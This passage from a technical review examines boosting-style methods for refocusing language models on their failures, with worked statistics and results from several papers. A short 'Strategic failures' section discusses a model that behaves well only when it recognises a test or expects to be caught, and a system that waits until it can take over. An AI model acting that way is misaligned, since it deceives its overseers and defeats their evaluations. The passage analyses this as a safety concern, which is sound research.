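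The arbiter matters more if the refocused call breaks more correct answers. If the call recovers 80 failures and breaks 100 successes, its error is 26%, worse than the first call's. It still has an edge of about 10 points on the rebalanced pool, and an arbiter that is wrong on 30% of the 180 disagreements lowers the total error to 21.4%. With more than two possible answers, the calls can disagree and both be wrong, in which case choosing between them doesn't help.

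Real calls vary from one to the next, which makes it easy to mistake luck for refocusing. Some of the 240 failures will be bad luck on questions that the model usually gets right, and simply asking again will recover many of them. After a failure, another call with the same prompt succeeds with probability p̄(1 − ρ), and after a success with probability p̄ + ρ(1 − p̄). Averaging the two and subtracting one half gives its edge on the rebalanced pool:

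edge of an ordinary repeat = (p̄ − ½)(1 − ρ)

For the model that is right 90% of the time on most questions and 20% of the time on the rest, p̄ is 0.76 and ρ is 0.43, so a repeat call with the same prompt has an edge of 14.8 points, slightly more than the refocused call's. On average, the repeat call would correct 104 of the 240 failures and get 104 of the successes wrong.

A trial of refocusing therefore needs to compare the refocused prompt with fresh calls that use the original prompt. It also helps to count a question as a failure only if a large vote with the original prompt gets it wrong. Boosting would eventually distinguish a repeat call from a prompt that changed p(x) on the hard questions, because it moves more weight to those questions. Once they hold more than four sevenths of the weight, a repeat call has no edge, but a prompt that changed p(x) on them might still have one.

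### A judge with the same blind spots

School mathematics problems have answer keys, but the work people most want to make reliable seldom does, so the obvious substitute is another language model that judges the answers. In the example, suppose the judge makes the same mistake as the first call on 160 of the 240 failed questions. It then counts those 160 as successes and marks only the other 80 as failures.

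Rebalancing now gives half the weight to the 80 marked failures and half to the other 920 questions. The 160 unmarked failures fall from 16% of the weight to 8.7%, whereas correct labels would have raised them to 33%. They are also labelled as successes, so a new version that gets one of them right appears to have turned a success into a failure. Refocusing with this judge would preserve the shared mistakes. Random labelling errors, by contrast, don't all favour the model's existing answers.

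Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models from the Helm leaderboard to grade one another. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overestimate was largest for models from the judge's own company or family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same risk in medicine, where a judge may rate clinical text highly despite errors that its whole model family tends to miss.

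Such results may not all be due to favouritism, since a judge can also accept a wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that tests of self-preference often use questions the judge got wrong. As a fairer test, it proposes comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a similarly wrong answer from another model of similar ability. This matters for refocusing because hiding who wrote an answer might cure favouritism, but it wouldn't enable the judge to recognise a mistake it would make itself.

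Asking the same judge repeatedly makes its verdicts more consistent without removing its blind spots, as Peng and colleagues found with GPT-OSS-120B. Different judges can share biases too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that language models' ratings of a reply's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Averaging ratings from several such judges would leave that bias in place.

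Even judges of different kinds can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when instructed to avoid the overly literal reading that might have caused them. Some of these "errors" may reflect unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and the data could not separate the possible causes. Checks that run the model's code or measure what happened in the world are less likely to share the model's errors.

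### What disagreement reveals without labels

In the 1,000-question example, the 118 disagreements between two calls can be found without labels. One call must be wrong on each, so the average error rate is at least 5.9%. The actual average is 21.9%, because both calls are also wrong on another 160 questions. Without labels, those shared errors can't be distinguished from the 722 questions that both calls answered correctly.

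The third step of Schapire's construction uses disagreements, which can be detected without labels, so a system can decide when to call an arbiter on a new question. Labelling only the 118 disagreements would be enough to train an arbiter and would take much less work than labelling the whole pool. But it would not uncover any of the shared errors. Finding those requires checking the questions on which the calls agree, where about 18% of the answers are wrong.

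Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well automatic detectors find such errors. They called an error self-consistent if a model's most probable answer was wrong and fifteen random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on general knowledge and science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

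The detectors gave each answer a score for how likely it was to be wrong. The table shows the range of results across four models and two sets of questions. Each number is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
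| The model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among the detectors that needed no training, comparing samples was the best at finding inconsistent errors, but it did about as well as guessing on self-consistent errors. The classifiers did better, but they too depend on a labelled pool, because they were trained on answers marked right or wrong.

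A second model helped because it often did not share the first model's consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Agreement was higher in the Colombian law test, where models that missed the same question usually chose the same wrong option, but that result excludes questions only one model missed, and multiple choice offers few wrong options. The 9.6% also excludes cases where Llama made the same error in some samples but not all. Even so, it suggests that a different model can flag many failures that more copies of the first model would not reveal.

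### Strategic failures

This section has so far considered only failures caused by limited ability or bad luck. A model might also answer the pool correctly because it recognises a test, and behave differently later. The pool would then contain no failures to reweight and no disagreements between calls. All copies of the model might also change their behaviour in response to the same signal, in which case a vote over them would offer little protection.

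According to Shah, a core question of AI safety is whether a system behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting until it can take over. Shah notes that the natural test, giving the system enough power to take over and seeing what it does, was never an option.

Refocusing could still work on strategic failures that someone catches, but the correction might not generalise as intended. Fine-tuning on those cases rewards good behaviour where the model was caught, so a model that gets better at recognising where it will be caught, and behaves well only there, is rewarded equally.

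Ordinary statistics cannot show which of these happened. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 questions drawn at random from real use, its failure rate on such questions is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound may not hold for later questions if the model can distinguish them from the test questions. Even if it can't, a 0.3% failure rate may be far too high. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler argued that a very intelligent system with some influence over the world could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions. Boosting needs failures to learn from, but the first failure of such a system could be irrecoverable.

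## Trials of refocusing a language model on past mistakes

Most trials have refocused models on harmless failures, such as wrong answers to school mathematics problems, where an answer key shows which attempts failed. Depending on the trial, researchers change the prompt, the weights on the training examples, the model's parameters or the training data between attempts. Some methods beat a plain vote over the same number of calls or models, usually by a few percentage points. But their main results are accuracy scores, which rarely show whether later attempts fail on different questions or are simply better.

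### Prompts built from hard problems

A few-shot prompt shows a language model several solved problems before the question. Pitis, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Prompt Ensembles for Large Language Models*, borrowed from boosting to choose those problems. Their main model was Codex, which OpenAI has since discontinued. The standard version of the method needs a small set of problems with known answers, 200 each for the tests AQUA and GSM8K, and has four steps:

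1. Sample ten worked solutions to every training problem with the current prompt, and add them to the solutions from earlier prompts.
2. Drop the problems that no solution got right, and rank the rest by how few solutions did.
3. Pick eight of the 24 hardest at random, and attach to each one of the model's own longer correct solutions.
4. Use these eight as the next prompt. After ten prompts, ask each new question ten times with each prompt and return the most common of the 100 answers.

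AdaBoost would put the most weight on problems that every prompt fails. This method drops them, because the model has produced no correct solution to use as an example. It therefore concentrates on problems where the per-question success rate, p(x), is low but not close to zero.

The table shows accuracy with up to 100 answers per question, averaged over three runs.

| Test | One prompt | Ten prompts with random examples | Ten boosted prompts | Boosted prompts without labels |
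|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA (algebra) | 57.0% | 61.3% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0% | 83.2% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| MMLU570 (many subjects) | 70.2% | 70.4% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| CMATH420 (competition mathematics) | 36.8% | 36.5% | 38.7% | 39.0% |

The one-prompt column is a vote over independent copies, and the random examples are a form of bagging. The bagged and boosted prompts draw on the same labelled problems and use the model's longer solutions, so the gap between them, 0.8 to 2.2 points, measures the effect of choosing hard problems. On AQUA, random examples provide 4.3 of the 6.4 points that boosting gains over a single prompt. AQUA has only 254 test questions, so boosting's lead over bagging there amounts to about five questions. Weighting the votes with a version of AdaBoost's formula raised or lowered accuracy by at most half a point.

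Much of the gain seems to come from replacing a mediocre prompt. When Pitis and colleagues started from a nonsense prompt, the label-free version raised accuracy on GSM8K from 70.3% to 79.7%. When they started from the usual prompt, it raised accuracy from 81.0% to 83.3%. They also tried a prompt whose examples had especially long worked solutions. Assembling such a prompt takes a larger data set or manual work. A plain vote with it scored 85.1% on GSM8K, almost the same as the boosted prompts in the table, and 40.4% on CMATH420, better than the boosted prompts. Boosting from that prompt raised accuracy by half a point on two tests and lowered it by about half a point on the other two.

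The gain could come from boosted prompts being more accurate individually or from pairs of them failing together less often. Pitis and colleagues report the accuracy of the whole vote, which does not distinguish between these explanations. Their map of the examples in the first five prompts shows a widening range of problems, but prompts with varied examples can still fail on the same questions.

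The label-free version counts the most common answer as right if at least 70% or 80% of the ensemble's answers agree, depending on the test, and builds the next prompt from problems that only just reach that threshold. It stops asking a question once the answers reach the threshold, so it needs fewer calls than the other methods. On GSM8K, only 280 of the 1,319 questions were still being asked in the tenth round. This version beat repeated calls on three of the four tests in the table but lost by 2.1 points on MMLU570. It cannot detect when the model consistently gets a question wrong, and may use the wrong answer as an example in the next prompt. Lower thresholds let more wrong answers into the prompts and could reduce accuracy sharply.

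Boosted prompts also need a fairly capable model, because the model must write correct solutions for its own prompts. Boosting theory, by contrast, allows the learner to be weak. In single runs with 40 answers per question, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 72.0% on AQUA with one prompt, 75.2% with bagged prompts and 76.4% with boosted prompts. The much weaker text-curie-001 scored 18.1%, 18.5% and 14.2% respectively.

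A related method, *PREFER* (2023), writes new prompts by reflecting on the problems earlier prompts failed to solve. It treats each prompt as a weak learner that handles only part of the problem space.

*PromptBoosting* (Hou, O'Connor and colleagues, 2022) applied AdaBoost itself but left the prompts unchanged. The method classifies texts with a model that fills in blanks. To judge a film review, for example, it adds "A truly … movie" and uses the model's probabilities for words that could fill the gap. A word such as "great" can stand for a positive review and "terrible" for a negative one. In each round, the method picks one of ten fixed prompts at random and searches for the pair of words that best separates the labelled reviews under AdaBoost's current weights.

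The language model needs to process each review only ten times, once per prompt, however many rounds follow. Later rounds reinterpret the same ten outputs, so they can correct a mistake only if those outputs contain the necessary information. Hou and colleagues report that the method matches or beats full fine-tuning, which retrains all the model's parameters. Full fine-tuning is a strong baseline, but this comparison does not show how much reweighting adds to an ordinary vote over the ten prompts.

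### Weights on tokens

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, used AdaBoost's weights to train a sequence of weak language models, which they call experts, so that together they could supervise a stronger one. EnsemW2S gives a weight to every token (a word or part of a word) in the training answers. For each new expert, it draws tokens at random according to their weights and trains the expert only on those tokens, kept in their original sentences. It then raises the weights of the tokens that the expert predicts wrongly. To answer a new question, it multiplies each expert's probabilities for the next token by that expert's voting weight and adds up the results.

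An expert's weighted error must be below one half in AdaBoost, which is a lot to ask when the model chooses among thousands of possible tokens. EnsemW2S requires only that the expert's error, ε, is below the error of the model before any fine-tuning, ε_pre. The voting weight is

ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln(ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre))

The first term is AdaBoost's voting weight, and the sum is positive exactly when the expert beats the untuned model. The update multiplies the weight of each token the expert missed by (1 − ε)ε_pre / (ε(1 − ε_pre)). After rescaling, the missed tokens have a total weight of ε_pre, so that expert no longer meets the requirement of an error below ε_pre. AdaBoost does the same with one half in place of ε_pre.

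Agrawal and colleagues state that the training error falls exponentially under this condition, but their proof contains a mistake. It needs the total weight before rescaling to be below one. By their own formula that total is (1 − ε)/(1 − ε_pre), which is above one whenever the expert meets the requirement. The argument behind AdaBoost's bound gives a different result for a weighted vote over the experts' most probable tokens:

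training error ≤ ∏ √(ε_t(1 − ε_t) / (ε_pre(1 − ε_pre)))

If the untuned model misses at most half the tokens, every factor is below one and the claimed decline follows. If it misses 80% of them, the factor is below one only for experts that miss less than 20%, so beating the untuned model does not guarantee a decline.

The main experiments compared up to five experts with a single expert. An appendix also compares them with five models with equal voting weights. The table shows how accurately experts based on Qwen2.5-3B answered test questions similar to the training questions.

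| Test | One expert | Five with equal weights | EnsemW2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0% | 52.8% | 57.0% |
| Quartz (qualitative reasoning) | 81.3% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 61.7% | 56.3% | 64.0% |

Agrawal and colleagues describe the equal-weight vote as similar to bagging, but they mention only fixing the voting weights, not training each model on an independent random sample. If the later models were trained on the reweighted tokens, they may have been worse than the first, which would explain why adding them lowered accuracy by about five points on two tests. EnsemW2S also had an advantage because its number of experts was chosen on separate validation questions, while the equal-weight vote always used five. A fairer test would train five experts on random resamples and choose how many to use in the same way.

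The strong model, Qwen2.5-7B, benefited from the better supervision. On ARC, it scored 56.7% after training on one expert's answers, 58.7% after training on the ensemble's answers, and 59.4% after training on the correct answers.

With the older and smaller Pythia models, fewer token errors did not always mean more right answers. On Quartz, where guessing gives about 50%, boosting raised the smallest model's token accuracy from 18% to about 26%, but the share of right answers stayed near 50%. When the models were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, boosting lowered the share of right answers for four of the five model sizes. Many tokens in a multiple-choice answer do little to distinguish it from the alternatives, so an expert can do better on tokens without doing better on questions.

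### Models that correct a predecessor

Chen, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *LLMBOOST*, built a chain of two to four models in which each later model is trained to correct the one before it. The first model receives ordinary fine-tuning. Wherever it ranks a wrong token above the right one on the training data, training rewards the second model for ranking the right token above that wrong one. The second model also receives the first model's internal activations as input while both process the text. The system then adds a fraction of the second model's scores for its two highest-scoring tokens to the first model's scores and picks the token with the highest total.

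This is closer to gradient boosting, in which each new predictor estimates the remaining error, than to a vote. Chen and colleagues prove that adding a small enough share of the new model's scores reduces the expected squared error if that model predicts the remaining error well enough. Like the weak learner's edge, this condition is an assumption that training may not satisfy.

Training against a particular wrong answer can help a plurality vote even if the new model's answer is also wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, a large vote picks that wrong answer. But if later models spread that 40% evenly over four wrong answers, the right answer becomes the most common one, as long as no other wrong answer exceeds 30%. On a yes-or-no question, a model can avoid the wrong answer only by giving the right one. LLMBoost penalises repetition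 only where the label shows that the predecessor was wrong, so it avoids the main problem with rewarding disagreement for its own sake.

The table compares three linked models with a vote of three models of the same size. The scores are averages over four arithmetic tests.

| Base model | One model | Vote of three | LLMBoost with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.1% | 60.1% | 61.4% |
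| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.5% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 74.2% | 77.2% | 78.2% |

LLMBoost led by 1.0 to 2.7 points. Its lead was often larger with only two models, but that comparison is less informative because two models that disagree cannot form a majority. A fourth model added at most 0.1 points on average for the two base models that Chen and colleagues tested in ensembles of four.

Some of LLMBoost's lead over voting does not come from refocusing. On two of the arithmetic tests, a pair of Qwen2.5-7B models averaged 89.0% with voting and 91.5% with LLMBoost. Without the reward for correcting the predecessor's errors, LLMBoost scored 90.3%, so about half of its lead remained. Without the connection between the models' internal activity, it scored 89.9%. That connection makes the chain behave partly like one larger model. A single Qwen2.5-14B, about as large as the pair, scored 80.1% on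 the full set of arithmetic tests, and the pair scored 80.2%.

Chen and colleagues also varied LLMBoost's settings on the same arithmetic tests as in the main comparison. For instance, changing the share of the second model's scores that the system adds moved the average over three tests between 71.2% and 72.3% for a pair of Llama-3.1-8B models. If they chose the settings by these results, part of a one-point lead over voting could be due to tuning.

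*Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses boosting as only one part of its method. The method sorts ten language tasks into groups that train well together and fits an adapter to each group. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a model without changing the rest of it. A boosting step then takes the group with the highest training error and fits another adapter to the gap between 1 and the probability the current adapters assign to the right answer. If that probability is 0.7, the new adapter is trained to supply the missing 0.3.

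The complete method raised average accuracy from 78.6% for a single adapter to 88.6%. The boosting step reduced training error by 18% but added only 0.4 points of test accuracy. In an earlier comparison by Li and colleagues, an ensemble with one adapter per task and no boosting beat a single adapter by 10.8 points. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from having separate adapters for tasks that interfere with one another.

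### Spending outside help on unsolved problems

A model cannot learn from its own correct solutions to a problem if it never solves it. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, analysed a method that obtains answers to such problems from an outside source, such as human experts. The source may be unreliable, but it must answer at least a fraction β of any set of problems correctly, including a set that contains only the hardest ones. Each round has four steps:

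1. The current model answers every problem k times, and a checker identifies the right answers.
2. The problems without a right answer go to the outside source.
3. The training data gain the model's right answers, along with all the answers from the outside source, right or wrong. The outside answers have a fixed total weight α.
4. The next model trains on all the data collected so far.

Amin and colleagues proved that the final model's error on these problems is at most ε, with high probability, after T rounds if

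T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

If α equals ε, the number of rounds is of order ln(1/ε)/β, because each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − β of the remaining problems unsolved. With β at 10% and a target error of 1%, the bound requires 74 rounds. With 7,000 problems, the model must answer each one about 175 times per round.

AdaBoost needs on the order of ln(1/ε)/γ² rounds, where the edge γ measures how far a hypothesis beats a coin toss. The difference arises because β is instead measured against a source that is always wrong. AdaBoost needs many hypotheses to outvote the errors, but once a right answer from the outside source enters the training data, the model can reproduce it and the checker can recognise it, so the answer doesn't need to win a vote.

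The proof assumes that the model learns to reproduce the exact mix of answers in its training data for every problem, so it covers only the problems in the training set. The requirement on β is also hard to meet, because human experts may solve far fewer of the problems that remain after several rounds. Amin and colleagues suggest that the improving model could help by giving the experts nearly correct solutions to repair.

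The trials used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The outside source was another Gemma 2 2B that made many attempts, with an answer key or tests to pick out the correct ones. It made the same total number of attempts whether it received the unsolved problems or a random selection of equal size, which makes the comparison a fair test of refocusing. The table shows results after five rounds of training. "Solved at least once" means at least one correct solution in eight attempts per training problem on GSM8K, or in 32 on MBPP.

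| Training data | GSM8K, solved at least once | GSM8K, new problems | MBPP, solved at least once | MBPP, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.6% | 21.9% | 69.8% | 27.4% |
| The model's own right answers | 72.8% | 37.1% | 69.0% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus outside answers to random problems | 78.3% | 42.0% | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| The same, plus outside answers to unsolved problems | 84.3% | 44.6% | 84.0% | 32.8% |

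On new GSM8K problems, training with outside answers added 4.9 points over training on the model's own answers, and focusing the outside answers on unsolved problems added another 2.6, for a total of 7.5. When half of the outside answers were wrong, focusing added 1.2 points. On new MBPP problems, focusing made no clear difference, possibly because the training set had only 374 problems.

The share of problems solved at least once comes closest to showing whether refocusing changes which questions fail. On MBPP, training on the model's own right answers raised the accuracy of a single attempt on the training problems from 22.7% to 62.6%, but did not increase the share solved at least once. It made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, much as voting does. Focused outside help raised that share from 69.8% to 84.0%, so it also changed p(x) on many problems that the model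 had almost never solved. But the model was trained on these problems and may have memorised some of the solutions.

The source in this experiment was initially no more capable than the model it helped. It solved some previously unsolved problems by making more attempts and checking them against known answers. The final system is a single model that answers once, so its accuracy is not directly comparable with that of a vote over many calls.

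### Revising one answer

The simplest way to refocus a model is to show it the answer it gave and ask it to try again. This needs no training and no pool of past questions, but without outside feedback the model must also work out whether that answer was wrong.

For a given question, let f be the probability that a revision fixes a wrong answer and b the probability that it breaks a right one. If these probabilities stay the same from one revision to the next, accuracy on that question approaches

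f / (f + b)

Let f be the probability that a revision fixes a wrong answer and b the probability that it breaks a right one. A fresh call that ignores the earlier answer has f = p(x) and b = 1 − p(x), so its accuracy stays at p(x). Repeated revision exceeds p(x) in the long run only if it fixes wrong answers often enough relative to how often it breaks right ones. Its long-run accuracy exceeds one half only if f is greater than b.

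Suppose a single call answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p(x) = 0.6, and each revision corrects a wrong answer with probability f = 0.3 and spoils a right one with probability b = 0.1. After eight revisions, or nine calls in all, the last answer is right 74.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a majority vote of nine independent calls. With 21 calls, revision reaches 75.0% and the vote reaches 82.6%. Revision has a clearer advantage if p(x) is below one half but the model can still recognise the right answer. With p(x) at 0.2 and the same f and b, revision again approaches 75%, while a vote of nine is almost always wrong. Comparing equal numbers of calls understates the computation revision needs, because each revision has to process the earlier answer as well as the question.

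Whether f exceeds b depends on whether the model is better at judging an answer than at producing one. Watts and Sokol's checkers were better at judging, but they saw only the problem and the final answer. A model that revises its own work also sees its earlier reasoning and may repeat the same mistake. Simply telling it to reconsider may raise both f and b.

With outside feedback, such as a program that tests each answer, the model does not have to judge its own work. Independent calls can use the same feedback, because a reliable test can identify a correct answer even if it appears only once. Revision with the same test outperforms independent calls only if an attempt that follows a failed one is more likely to succeed than a fresh call.
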